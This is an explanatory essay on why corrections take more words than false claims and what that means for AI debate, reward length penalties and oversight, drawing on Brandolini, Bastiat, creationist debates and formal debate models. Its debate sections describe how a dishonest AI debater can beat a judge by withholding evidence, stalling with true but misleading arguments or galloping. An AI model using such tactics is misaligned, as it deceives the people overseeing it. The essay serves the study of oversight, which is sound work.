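# The asymmetry in length between making a claim and correcting it

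## What the asymmetry is and how it can be measured

Length asymmetry is the difference in length between the text needed to state a claim and the text needed to show that it is false. For more than two centuries people have complained about it, usually saying that a falsehood is brief and its correction long. It now matters in artificial intelligence because several methods for training and checking AI systems limit the number of words a system may use, or reward it for using fewer. If true answers tend to need more words than false ones, such limits favour falsehood. If false answers tend to need more, the limits may be harmless or even helpful.

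The claim that Albert Einstein failed mathematics at school is a convenient example. The table gives the claim in its shortest natural form, followed by a statement that it is false (a denial), an explanation of why it is false (a refutation), and an explanation that also includes what is true instead (a correction).

| | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Einstein failed mathematics at school. | 5 |
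| Denial | Einstein did not fail mathematics at school. | 7 |
| Refutation | At his Munich school Einstein's marks in mathematics ran between 1 and 2, with 1 the best mark. At his Swiss school he left with 6 in algebra and 6 in geometry, with 6 the best mark. | 37 |
| Correction | The refutation, and then: What he did fail, at sixteen, was the entrance examination for the Zurich polytechnic, chiefly through weak French. The legend may come from his Swiss school, which reversed its grading scale in 1896, so that his top mark in algebra changed from 1 to 6. | 82 |

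Einstein's own denial took only five words. Time's *Did Einstein flunk math?* reports that a rabbi in Princeton showed him a newspaper column in 1935 with the headline "Greatest living mathematician failed in mathematics", and he laughed and replied, "I never failed in mathematics." By contrast, the refutation is about seven times as long as the claim, and the correction is about sixteen times as long.

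Ten of the refutation's thirty-seven words only explain which end of the grading scale is best, but they are necessary. Princeton University Press notes in its edition of Einstein's papers that when he entered the Swiss school in Aarau in 1895, the highest course mark was 1 and the lowest was 6. A reader who knew that scale and saw a 6 in algebra without the explanation would think the refutation confirmed the claim. John Stachel, the editor of the papers, suspected that people who saw the school records had made a similar mistake, according to *Einstein's schooldays*, a reprinted New York Times report.

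Each of these ratios depends on the reader as well as the claim. A reader who trusts the speaker needs only the denial, but one who suspects that the marks are invented will also want to know where they come from, which makes the correction longer still. A word count therefore means little unless we specify which reader the correction has to satisfy.

### Writing, finding and reading

The text a refuter must write is easy to confuse with two other costs: the work of finding the flaw, and the text a judge must read before deciding. (A judge here is the person, or the weaker AI model, that decides a debate or grades an answer.)

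In the Einstein case, the work needed to find the flaw has changed a good deal over the years, while the refutation has stayed the same length. In 1929 a principal at the Munich school only had to open a file of old marks to check a press report that Einstein had been a very bad student, as Open Culture's *Albert Einstein's Grades* (2020) recounts. Allied bombing destroyed the school in 1944 and no record of the marks survives there, so nobody can repeat the check and everyone relies on the principal's report. The Swiss documents do survive, but someone had to search archives for them. Princeton University Press' *Final Grades, Aargau Kantonsschule* reproduces the school's list of 5 September 1896 with the two sixes on it, and the publisher adds that Einstein's average in the written leaving examination, five and one third out of six, was the highest in his class.

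A judge who accepts the refuter's quotations as accurate can stop after thirty-seven words, but one who trusts neither side must also read the list of marks and the school's announcement about the grading scale.

Each of these costs can be large while the other two are small, as some invented cases make plain:

- A proof of two hundred pages contains one bad step. A specialist may need weeks to find it, but the report is short ("Line 40 on page 112 divides by zero") and the judge checks a single line.
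- A seller says that a contract of three hundred pages contains a refund clause, and it does not. The buyer learns this from a keyword search in a second and says so in five words, yet a judge who believes nobody must read the whole contract, because an absence has no page number.
- An accountant gives a wrong total for a column of ten thousand figures. The refuter writes out every running total, which is long but mechanical. If the accountant must then name the line in dispute, the judge checks one addition.

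In the last case the long text is still necessary because the accountant could have disputed any line of it, but the judge never reads most of it. Several of the AI methods in later sections depend on this gap between what one party writes and what another reads.

### Brandolini's law and its forerunners

The best-known statement of the asymmetry is Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle, which holds that refuting bullshit takes "an order of magnitude" more energy than producing it, or about ten times as much. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted it on Twitter in January 2013. Before posting it, he had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and had then watched a television talk show with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio.

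Brandolini's law is about energy, not words, and the two can differ widely. Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, said he spent three days checking a popular video about COVID-19 that a pineapple importer had made in fifteen minutes. At eight hours a day, that is a ratio of nearly a hundred to one, about ten times Brandolini's figure. But Yates spent those days checking each claim, phoning experts and transcribing the interviews as well as writing. Most of that work went into finding out what was wrong, and it would have taken just as long if the published article had been one paragraph long.

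Brandolini's law is also an observation rather than a measurement. Itamar, in *Brandolini's Law*, a newsletter on responding to misinformation, says it is not an empirical fact and is sometimes wrong. Counterexamples are easy to find. A faulty proof of a famous theorem, for instance, may take months to write and a competent mathematician ten minutes to refute. Measuring the asymmetry would require a sample of false claims that includes those nobody bothered to answer, because the cases people cite for the law are nearly all falsehoods that persisted, and these probably take more work to refute than most.

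Two older statements are closer to the present subject because they are about length. In *Letters on Infidelity*, a defence of Christianity against sceptical writers, the English clergyman George Horne complained that "pertness and ignorance" need only three lines to raise a question that a learned person may need thirty pages to answer. At thirty lines to a page, the answer would be three hundred times as long as the question. Horne first published the book at Oxford in 1784, though the remark is sometimes dated to 1786, the year of the second edition.

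Horne's explanation is mostly about the research that an answer requires. Horne attributed difficulties in the Old Testament to the distance of the times, modern readers' imperfect knowledge of the customs and language, and errors of translation, and said that settling them takes "many and painful" researches. Horne added that people "like short objections better than long answers", which would put the longer answer at a disadvantage even if the research took no effort.

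The French economist Frédéric Bastiat complained in *Economic Sophisms* that opponents of free trade "need only a few words to set forth a half-truth", while showing that it is a half-truth takes "long and arid dissertations". According to *The Collected Economic Sophisms of Bastiat* (2015), he finished the book in November 1845 and it probably came out at the end of that year, though the printed copies are dated 1846.

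Bastiat's reason differs from Horne's. The free trader already knows the flaw and has nothing to look up, so all the effort goes into writing and reading the correction. One of Bastiat's examples is the remark that a machine has put thirty workmen out on the street. The remark is true, and everyone understands it at once. The error lies in the conclusion that machinery is an evil. To dislodge that conclusion, the economist must trace a whole chain of the machine's further effects, most of them spread thinly over many people. A half-truth is also harder to refute than the Einstein story, because no document contradicts it.

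However, the book is some evidence against its own introduction. It consists of twenty-two short essays, many of them comic, and its first edition had 166 pages. The petition of the candle-makers, a mock appeal to the government, took up about four pages of the journal that first printed it. A gifted writer can apparently make a correction much shorter relative to the claim, at least for readers who enjoy the humor.

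### Debate and reinforcement learning

Much of the recent interest in the asymmetry comes from debate, a method of supervising AI systems that OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question, taking turns to reply to each other, and then a judge picks the winner. The winner receives a reward, so over many debates the systems learn to make whatever arguments win. In OpenAI's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess. The full reasoning behind either answer may be far too long to show anyone, but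 the judge reads only the one line of dispute the debaters pursued. The method works only if the debater arguing for the true answer, called the honest debater, usually wins.

OpenAI tested the idea on a small visual task. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from only six non-black pixels. When the pixels were drawn at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each declared a digit, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The honest debater won 88.9% of these games, so the judge did much better than with random pixels even though a liar chose half of what it saw. The result is encouraging for short contests, but it does not carry over directly to arguments in words, because a debater can write a false sentence as easily as a true one but can only reveal genuine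 pixels.

Debate is one use of reinforcement learning, a general way of training a model by scoring what it does. The model produces an answer to a prompt. A grader, which may be a person, another model or a simple program, gives the answer a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers with high scores become more likely and answers with low scores less so, and the cycle repeats a great many times. The model has no access to what its designers wanted except through the score, so any habit that raises the score tends to spread, including habits the designers would dislike. In a debate the score is the judge's verdict. In other training it may be a rating of a single answer, and the designers may subtract a length penalty, a term that lowers the score of longer outputs:

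*reward = grader's score − (penalty per word × number of words)*

Suppose the penalty is 0.01 points per word. The 82-word correction about Einstein then loses 0.82 points, and the seven-word denial loses 0.07. Unless the grader rates the correction more than 0.75 points above the denial, training will push the model towards the denial. The five-word falsehood loses only 0.05, so the grader has to recognize that it is false for training to steer the model away from it.

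### The two views

On one view, corrections need more space than claims. Someone can make a false claim without giving evidence by relying on what the audience already believes, but correcting it takes evidence, context and often an alternative explanation. Equal word limits therefore disadvantage the honest side, and a dishonest opponent can make this worse with a Gish gallop, making more weak arguments than anyone has time to answer.

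The opposite view is that a lie is easier to refute than to defend. A lie has to fit every fact an opponent might raise, so refuting it takes only one fact that doesn't fit. Given a chance to reply, the honest side should then be able to win in few words, while the liar runs out of space.

Which view is right, and under what conditions, matters in four settings where AI systems work within a limit on words. In debates before a judge, the limit may determine whether the honest debater can answer in time. Training that penalises long answers may lead a model to drop the qualifications that made an answer true. A summary has to leave things out, and a statement that was accurate in the full text may mislead without its context. In oversight that relies on short explanations, a person approves or stops an AI system's action after reading a few sentences about it, often written by the system itself.

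## The view that corrections need more room than claims

In public debates about evolution, a misleading claim can draw on what the audience already believes. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott gave an example in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994). A creationist tells the audience that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, has said that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. Gould was talking about how fast species change, but the creationist lets the audience think he doubted that they change at all.

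The claim takes ten words: "Gould says the fossil record does not support gradual evolution." For a listener who knows some biology, a correction about twice as long is enough: "Gould's point was that species change in bursts separated by long periods without much change. He never doubted that they change." Most people in the audiences Scott described would also need to learn that evolution can be fast or slow, and that a scientist's fame does not make a statement true, since the creationist is relying on Gould's reputation. The creationist does not have to give either explanation, because the argument only works on people who have not heard them.

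The background an audience lacks can take far longer to explain than the correction itself. While Scott was writing, a community college teacher called to say she had trouble convincing her students that their bodies are made of smaller parts. A biologist would have to explain atoms to such an audience before answering the claim that "radiometric dating doesn't work."

### The Gish gallop

The problem gets worse in a Gish gallop. Scott named this technique after Duane Gish, the leading debater of the Institute for Creation Research, an American creationist organisation. In the usual debate format, the creationist could talk for 45 minutes or an hour without interruption.

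Suppose each weak argument takes ten seconds to state and a minute to refute. In ten minutes the galloper makes sixty arguments, and in the next ten minutes the opponent answers ten of them, or one in six. Unless the galloper runs out of arguments, a longer debate does not raise that fraction, because the galloper gets more time too. If a refutation takes *r* times as long as a claim, a refuter with equal time can answer one claim in *r*. At the ten-to-one ratio of Brandolini's law, nine claims in ten would go unanswered.

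Scott noticed that the biologist got no credit for answering only some of the claims. The audience would grant that the creationist was wrong about radiometric dating and then ask why nobody had dealt with polonium halos, tiny rings of discoloured rock that creationists cite as evidence of a sudden creation. She called this the "Yeah, but..." syndrome.

Her essay is weaker evidence about length than it first appears, because the debates had other problems. Churches sponsored many of them and brought busloads of Gish's supporters, who might have sided with him even if the biologist had spoken for twice as long.

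Scott proposed a debate format in which the two sides agree on a narrow topic, the creationist speaks on it for ten minutes, the biologist replies for five, and the creationist gets two more. They then swap roles for another topic. Scott thought this gave the biologist "a fighting chance", even with only five minutes against the creationist's twelve in the first exchange. If she was right, the biologist had too little time per topic in the old format, and limiting the number of topics fixes this even when the refuter has less time overall. She also found she could do well on the radio, where she could interrupt Gish and ask whether his theory predicted something false.

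### Unanswered arguments in competitive debating

In some formats of competitive debating, the rules about time and unanswered arguments together reward something close to a Gish gallop. In policy debate, an American format, one team of two proposes a policy and another team, the negative, opposes it. Each side usually gets 26 minutes in total, according to Snider's *A Policy Debate*, but the order of the speeches leaves the proposing team short of time late in the debate. The opposing team speaks for eight minutes and then, after a short period of questions, for another five. The proposing team then has five minutes to "answer all neg issues" and defend its own case. Even if every argument took as long to answer as to make, five minutes would be enough to answer only 38% of the preceding thirteen.

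In competitive debate, failing to answer an argument can lose the round. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, written for volunteer judges at an American tournament, tells them that an unanswered argument is "automatically considered true", even if they personally disagree with it. A coach writing for Ethos Debate recalls that a single unanswered, or "dropped", argument in the five-minute speech could end the proposing team's chances.

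Garner, in *Argument Talk*, a column for lawyers, describes the strategy that follows from such a rule. Debaters make points very quickly, hoping that the opponent will run out of time before answering them all, a tactic they call spreading. A former high-school debater interviewed for the USC Digital Folklore Archives put the speed at 300 to 400 words a minute, or 1,800 to 2,400 words in a six-minute speech.

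The rule about drops makes sense because debaters choose neither the topic nor their side, and a judge who could reject arguments on personal grounds might decide the debate before it began. The judge guide also softens the rule: a team that drops an argument loses that argument but not necessarily the debate, and a team with more surviving arguments must still show that they matter more. However, comparing the importance of many arguments also takes time.

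The World Universities Debating Championships try to discourage galloping. Under their *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), speeches last seven minutes and speakers get no credit for the number of arguments alone. Judges don't credit an unanswered argument if it is wildly implausible or contradictory, and a team may reasonably skip a silly point that was marginal to the other side's speech. Speakers must also explain their examples to an imagined voter who reads newspapers but has no specialist knowledge. Merely mentioning the Laffer curve, which relates tax rates to tax revenue, gets no credit. Having to explain examples makes claims longer, which brings their length closer to that of a refutation without giving the refuter more time.

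A judge can look for the answer to a claim without waiting for the other side to supply it. Jonathan Massey, a lawyer who won the national debating championship in 1985, told Garner in an interview that as a young man he often pointed out to judges that the other side had failed to rebut a point. It never helped, and sometimes the judges came up with better arguments for his opponents than the opponents had made. He concluded that courts care about getting decisions right because a bad precedent affects people outside the case.

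Another lawyer, Steven Hirsch, told Garner that one can answer many arguments briefly by framing the question so that they all share a flaw, and then pointing out that flaw once. This works against a gallop whose arguments are variations on a single mistake, but is much less effective against a speaker who jumps from fossils to radioactive decay to the second law of thermodynamics.

### A model of debate with limited arguments

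In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey give this view a mathematical form. They wanted to know when debate between AI systems leads to true answers. Their simplest model, feature debate, generalises OpenAI's pixel game. It works as follows:

1. Chance picks a world, which is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole list. The judge sees none of it, but knows how probable each possible world was beforehand.
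2. The judge asks a question whose answer depends on some of the features. The answer is also a number between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Each debater names an answer.
3. The debaters take turns to reveal one feature per argument. The judge has patience for 2*N* arguments, so each debater gets *N*.
4. The judge calculates the average answer across all worlds that fit the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to this estimate wins.

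The score reflects the margin of victory:

*debater 1's score = |estimate − debater 2's answer| − |estimate − debater 1's answer|*

Debater 2 gets the same number with the opposite sign. The debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check one feature per debate. Kovařík and Carey measure how well a debate works by its error, the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

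They prove in Proposition 9 that the true answer wins if the answer depends on at most *N* features and both debaters play as well as possible. This holds because the honest debater has enough arguments to reveal every relevant feature, and the opponent cannot hide them again.

Proposition 10 concerns questions with one more relevant feature, *N* + 1 in total. The error can be 1, the maximum, in the worst world, and for some questions it averages one half across all worlds.

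The average of one half arises when a judge must decide whether an odd number of eleven switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Each debater has ten arguments. If either debater refuses to reveal any switches, the other can reveal only ten, and the judge will still think odd and even equally likely because the answer depends on the last switch. The debate has then been useless, but it hasn't made the judge any more confused.

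### An unfair question

Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side needs longer arguments than the other. Suppose all twenty parts of a machine passed inspection, and the judge asks whether they did. Each debater has ten arguments, and the judge initially considers each part equally likely to have passed or failed.

The honest debater reveals ten parts that passed. The dishonest debater, who says that at least one part failed, spends ten arguments on irrelevant features such as the colour of the paint. Ten parts remain unknown, so the judge's probability that all twenty passed is

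*(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.*

Before the debate, the probability of the truth was (1/2)²⁰, less than one in a million. The honest debater has made the truth 1,024 times more probable but still loses badly to an opponent who has given no evidence. The problem is worse if the debaters can choose their answers, because the best answer for both is then 1/1,024 and neither has a reason to argue for the truth.

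The error in this example is slightly below the maximum of 1. To reach the maximum, Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value between 0 and 1 and ask whether all of them are exactly 1. The chance that an unseen feature is exactly 1 is then zero, so leaving out even one relevant feature keeps the judge's estimate at 0.

Now suppose one part failed. The honest debater settles the matter with a single argument by revealing that part. The dishonest debater cannot change the result by revealing ten parts that passed, or nineteen with a larger allowance.

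| Claim | Features needed to show that it is true | Features needed to show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty parts passed | 20 | 1 |
| At least one part failed | 1 | 20 |

The direction of the asymmetry therefore depends on the claim's logical form, not on whether it is true. A claim about everything takes more room to prove than to refute, and the reverse holds for a claim that something exists. Honest debaters are at a disadvantage when every part passed, but have the advantage when one failed.

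Outside the model, a claim's form only partly determines how long its correction must be. "There are no transitional forms" is a claim about all fossils, so one intermediate fossil should refute it. Yet Scott lists it among the claims that take a biologist much more talking to answer. The fossil helps only once the audience understands what makes it intermediate, whereas the judge in the model understands each feature immediately.

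The example also depends heavily on the judge's starting beliefs. If each part has an even chance of failing, the chance that all twenty parts are good is about one in a million, and a judge who doubts the machine will nearly always be right. But people mostly ask this question about machines that engineers built to pass. If the judge gives each part a 99% chance of being good, the chance that the ten unseen parts are all good is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the honest debater wins with the same ten arguments. The break-even point is about 93% per part. So an honest debater who lacks the room for a full proof can still win by relying on what the judge already believes, as the creationist did.

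A true claim can also need more room when the evidence for it is plentiful but weak. Kovařík and Carey study debates in which each argument is independent evidence. The judge can add up such evidence by measuring belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Zero means even odds, and positive numbers favour yes. Suppose the honest debater has thirty arguments for yes worth 0.5 each, and the dishonest one has three for no worth 2 each. With all the evidence, the total is 15 − 6 = 9, and the judge should be more than 99.9% sure of yes. If each debater may make only three arguments, the total is 1.5 − 6 = −4.5, and the judge puts the probability of yes at about 1%. Bastiat's example of the machine has this structure, because the losses are visible and the benefits are scattered.

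If the debaters present their strongest arguments first and a careful judge knows there are 33 in total, the judge can at least see that the remaining 27 could add up to 13.5 in favour of yes, which is enough to overturn the result.

A limit on the number of arguments does little harm in some other debates. Kovařík and Carey also consider questions in which each feature matters at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. If each side makes *N* arguments, the error is at most the range of possible answers divided by 2<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is √*N* rounded down. With nine arguments per side, the error is at most an eighth of the range, and with a hundred it is less than a thousandth.

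### Stalling and the last word

In feature debate, a dishonest debater can waste the opponent's time without saying anything false. Suppose the debater reveals that the manufacturer once recalled this type of bolt. The judge doubts the whole machine until the honest debater reveals that the recall covered a different batch, which returns the judge to the earlier answer.

Kovařík and Carey represent this by multiplying the original answer by a stalling function, *S*(*x*, *y*). The feature *x* is a possible problem and *y* is its possible fix:

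*S = 0 if x = 1 and y ≠ 1; otherwise S = 1*

Each feature can take any value between 0 and 1, so the judge considers it practically impossible that *x* is exactly 1 and at first ignores the problem that would cause. When the dishonest debater reveals that *x* = 1, the judge's estimate drops to 0, because the fix, *y* = 1, is just as improbable. The honest debater must then use an argument to reveal that *y* = 1. In a harder version, the problem goes away only if *k* separate features all equal 1, so the honest debater needs *k* rounds to answer one misleading argument.

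If the original answer takes *K* features to establish, and the dishonest debater raises *d* such problems that each take *k* arguments to answer, the honest debater needs *K* + *dk* arguments. Suppose *K* = 4, *k* = 3, and each debater is allowed ten arguments. Two problems bring the honest debater's total to ten, and a third brings it to thirteen, which is over the limit, although the dishonest debater has used only three arguments. Checking each statement for accuracy would not stop this gallop, because every statement in it is true.

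Stalling works especially well at the end of a debate, when the opponent has no turns left. Kovařík and Carey suggest using this last-mover advantage as a warning sign, by running the same debate in both orders and comparing the judge's final estimates. If the estimates are 0.2 and 0.8, the truth must be at least 0.3 away from one of them. In general, the worst-case error is at least half the gap.

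The gap is most extreme when the question is whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, and the judge expects nearly all of them to be off. Suppose they are all on, and there are too many to reveal them all. Each time a debater reveals one, the judge confidently changes the answer from odd to even or back again, so whoever speaks last wins.

But a small gap does not mean that a debate is working. The question about twenty parts ends at 1/1,024 whoever speaks first, and the judge is almost completely wrong either way.

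Debating competitions and courts have long had rules against raising new arguments at the end. WUDC forbids the final opposition speaker to introduce them, and Garner notes that courts routinely refuse to consider an argument that a party first raises in its reply brief. These rules stop people from holding back an argument until the other side can't reply, but they don't address an argument that comes earlier and takes too long to answer.

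### What the model leaves out

The judge in feature debate naively treats the revealed features as a random sample. A shrewder judge of the twenty parts would notice that the dishonest debater talked about paint when revealing one failed part would have won the debate instantly. The obvious explanation is that no part failed. Such a judge could reach the right answer after very few arguments, provided the debater could have found a failed part if there was one. The same reasoning does not help with the odd number of switches, since no single switch favours either side.

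The debaters also cannot make general claims. They can reveal that part seven passed, but they cannot say "all twenty passed" and invite the opponent to name an exception. Kovařík and Carey consider this a serious limitation and think high-level claims may be critical to the success of debate.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the point with a debate over whether an image shows a dog or a cat, in which the judge may inspect only one pixel. One debater says a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other replies that it is a collar on a white cat. They keep narrowing the disagreement until one says a particular pixel is white and the other says it is brown, and the judge looks at that pixel. Because a sentence about an ear covers many pixels, the debaters need far fewer arguments than if they revealed the image piece by piece.

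High-level claims also commit debaters to what they have said. Someone who has called the patch an ear cannot later call it a collar without losing credibility. Kovařík and Carey expect this to favour the honest debater, who only has to describe the world as it is, while the dishonest one has to keep an invented story consistent. They do not prove this, and they leave modelling such claims to future work. Proposition 10 therefore covers debates that present evidence one piece at a time, and does not set a minimum length for debates in ordinary language.

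However, ordinary language brings back some dangers that the model excludes. A debater who can say "all twenty passed" in three words can also falsely say "part seven failed" in three words. If the judge can check only one such statement, a gallop of false claims becomes possible again. General claims shorten a debate only if the judge can understand the point that finally decides it. A claim about a pixel is easy to understand, but the difference between how fast evolution happens and whether it happens may not be, as Scott's experience suggests.

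### The burden of proof

Argumentation theorists usually place the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim. That person must defend it when challenged, and the challenger need not prove the opposite. If an audience follows this rule, much of the length asymmetry disappears. "You have given no evidence for that" takes seven words, and one such sentence can answer a series of bare assertions.

Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge in Washington, told Garner that when one party in court has the burden of proof and has clearly not met it, the other may often choose to say little or nothing. But he warned that if one side says the record clearly establishes an important fact and the other does not respond, the court will often treat the fact as uncontested.

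WUDC has a rule that is useful against half-truths. A team must prove whatever its own arguments depend on, but it cannot place a burden on its opponents just by announcing one. In a debate about whether assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy, a team that argues it breaks international law must also show that illegality makes an act illegitimate, especially if the other side accepts that assassination is illegal. The same rule would require the creationist who quotes Gould to explain why a dispute about the speed of evolution casts doubt on its existence. The biologist could ask for that explanation in one sentence, without teaching the audience palaeontology.

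Scott advised scientists who insist on debating to attack specific creationist claims, such as the descent of all living things from the survivors of Noah's Ark, and not to defend evolution, which every decent university already teaches. The creationist then has to supply the long explanations.

A challenge of this kind may show that a claim lacks support, but it does not show that the claim is false, as a refutation would, and an audience that already believed the claim can go on believing it. Scott's opponents usually had such an audience.

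The rule can also work against the truth. In the machine example, the honest debater claims that all twenty parts passed but cannot prove it with only ten arguments, so the dishonest debater can reply that the case is incomplete. If the judge instead presumes that every part passed until someone names a failure, the honest debater wins easily, but a false claim that all the parts passed will also stand whenever nobody finds the part that failed.

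In policy debate, the burden of proof is on the team proposing a plan. According to the encyclopedia article *Policy debate*, that team loses unless it shows that its plan is better than the current situation. The AI debates that OpenAI proposed have no default loser, because each debater asserts its own answer. If both debaters run out of words before proving anything, the result depends on which answer the judge presumes to be true.

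## The view that a lie is easier to refute than to defend

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed AI debate at OpenAI, hoped that the honest debater would usually win before the debate reached its word limit. Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They added that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

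This view assumes that an opponent can ask for reasons. The reasons given for a false answer must contain a mistake, because valid reasoning from true statements never leads to a false conclusion. The opponent only has to show one mistake. A liar who defends that mistake must make another, which the opponent can attack in turn.

In OpenAI's game about a picture of a cat or a dog, for example, the honest player says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar cannot admit this, so he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. OpenAI staff who played the game informally found that the honest player tended to win. To be fair to the liar, they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, because inventing a detailed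 lie is hard work.

OpenAI also wanted judges to treat unanswered arguments differently from how policy debate judges do. A debater could win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if they ignored the rest. A debater using a Gish gallop would then lose to a single refutation. OpenAI expected some judges to find this rule unnatural. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one may still believe the moving one after the other has been refuted.

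The rule doesn't suit a case built from many pieces of weak evidence, because an opponent can truthfully call any one of them weak. OpenAI's remedy is to make debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point counts as a flaw only if the debater overstated it.

None of this helps a judge who hears only the liar. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an adviser for up to five minutes. When nobody told the participants which answers were right, an AI assistant that had always argued for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always argued for right answers persuaded them 38%. Arguing for the truth gave an adviser an advantage only when participants were already very confident in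 their own answers. So even if lies are easy to refute, people evidently don't often refute them on their own.

### Making the liar commit

In OpenAI's digit game, a simple case of a lie that faces an opponent, two debaters reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge. In one game the digit is a 5 and the liar says it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes have nothing. All the revealed pixels are genuine, but only a 5 fits them all. According to OpenAI, the honest debater succeeds because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

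The honest debater's 88.9% success rate with six pixels depended on a rule that required the liar to name a digit at the start. OpenAI also ran a version without the rule, in which the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
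| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater did better with two pixels against a liar who had committed to a digit than with three against a liar who had not. Against a committed liar, the honest debater's pixels have to rule out only one digit instead of nine. The honest debater did better even though the scoring gave the committed liar some help. OpenAI played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded.

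Most of the lies that survived were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. OpenAI suspects the reason is that debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The best evidence that a 5 is not an 8 is an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest debater could not point to it under the rules.

### Halving the dispute

OpenAI argues that long arguments are usually long because they branch into many sub-arguments, while a debate follows only one branch. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, explain that one branch can be enough if good debaters can predict which branches they would win. The loser would then have chosen a better branch if one had existed, so the result on one branch is evidence about all the others.

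Some arguments are long because they combine a great many small facts, and these need a different method. OpenAI's example is counting the prime numbers up to some limit. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes below 16, when in fact there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debate might go as follows:

1. The claimant has to divide the seven between the lower and upper halves of the range, and says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. The challenger disputes the three.
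2. The claimant divides the three, putting two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. The challenger disputes the two.
3. The claimant says that one of the two is 8 or 9 and the other is 10 or 11. The challenger disputes the first pair.
4. The claimant has to choose a number from that pair and says that 9 is prime. The judge notices that 9 is 3 × 3.

The parts must add up to the total at every step, so the claimant has to put the extra prime in one of them. The judge only adds small numbers and tests one number at the end. A range of about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) takes twenty halvings, and doubling the range adds one more.

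The same method works for a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before. The claimant gives the state of the calculation at the midpoint, the challenger says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until only one step is in dispute.

### Naming one gate

In the halving game, the judge still follows every turn. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little a judge could read and still decide correctly. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict, whatever the dishonest debater does. Each bit, a single 0 or 1, may come from the facts of the question or from the transcript of the debate. The definition neither counts nor limits what the debaters write.

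Their main tool is cross-examination, which in this theory means that one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a wrong one. They describe the calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one by a fixed rule. The proof works like this:

1. The claimant writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. The challenger names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If the last gate contradicts the claimant's own answer, the challenger can name that one.
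3. The judge reads the number of the gate, the value that the claimant wrote for it, and its two inputs. If the value breaks the gate's rule or the last gate contradicts the answer, the challenger wins. Otherwise the claimant wins.

Whenever they were one argument short, the debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model could not settle whether the number of switches that were on was odd or even. In an example with four switches, set to on, off, on and on, the claimant says that the number is even. Each gate keeps a running tally.

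| Gate | What it combines | Correct value | Claimant's value | Does the claimant's value follow from its inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch 1 (on) and switch 2 (off) | Odd | Odd | Yes |
| 2 | Gate 1 and switch 3 (on) | Even | Odd | No |
| 3 | Gate 2 and switch 4 (on) | Odd | Even | Yes |

A claimant who gives a false answer can choose where to put the mistake, but at least one gate must be wrong, because if every gate's value followed from its inputs, the last value would be the true answer. If the claimant is honest, every gate passes the test, so the challenger loses whichever gate they name.

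The challenger does have to name the gate where the falsehood enters. The table's value for gate 3 is wrong, but it follows correctly from the wrong value for gate 2, so a challenger who named gate 3 would lose.

Now take a circuit with 2<sup>20</sup> gates, or 1,048,576, which is enough to tally just over a million switches. The claimant writes 1,048,576 values. Naming one gate out of 2<sup>20</sup> takes 20 bits, and the gate's value and its two inputs take three more, so the judge reads at most 23 bits. In general,

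*debate query complexity ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3*

and doubling the size of the calculation costs the judge one extra bit.

### The lower bound and the main theorem

No set of rules could reduce the judge's reading much further. A judge who can read only one bit has one place to look. With two bits, the second place may depend on the value of the first bit, so there are up to three places the judge might look. With *q* bits there are at most 2<sup>*q*</sup> − 1. If the right answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, each of them must be among those places, because a switch that the judge could never read cannot affect who is able to win. The judge therefore needs at least log₂ *n* bits. For the switches in the large circuit, this is 21 bits, only two fewer than the proof uses. Letting the judge choose places at random and be wrong up to a third of the time would save at most about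 three bits.

The main theorem concerns how the judge's reading grows as questions get longer:

*PSPACE/poly = the questions with debate query complexity O(log n)*

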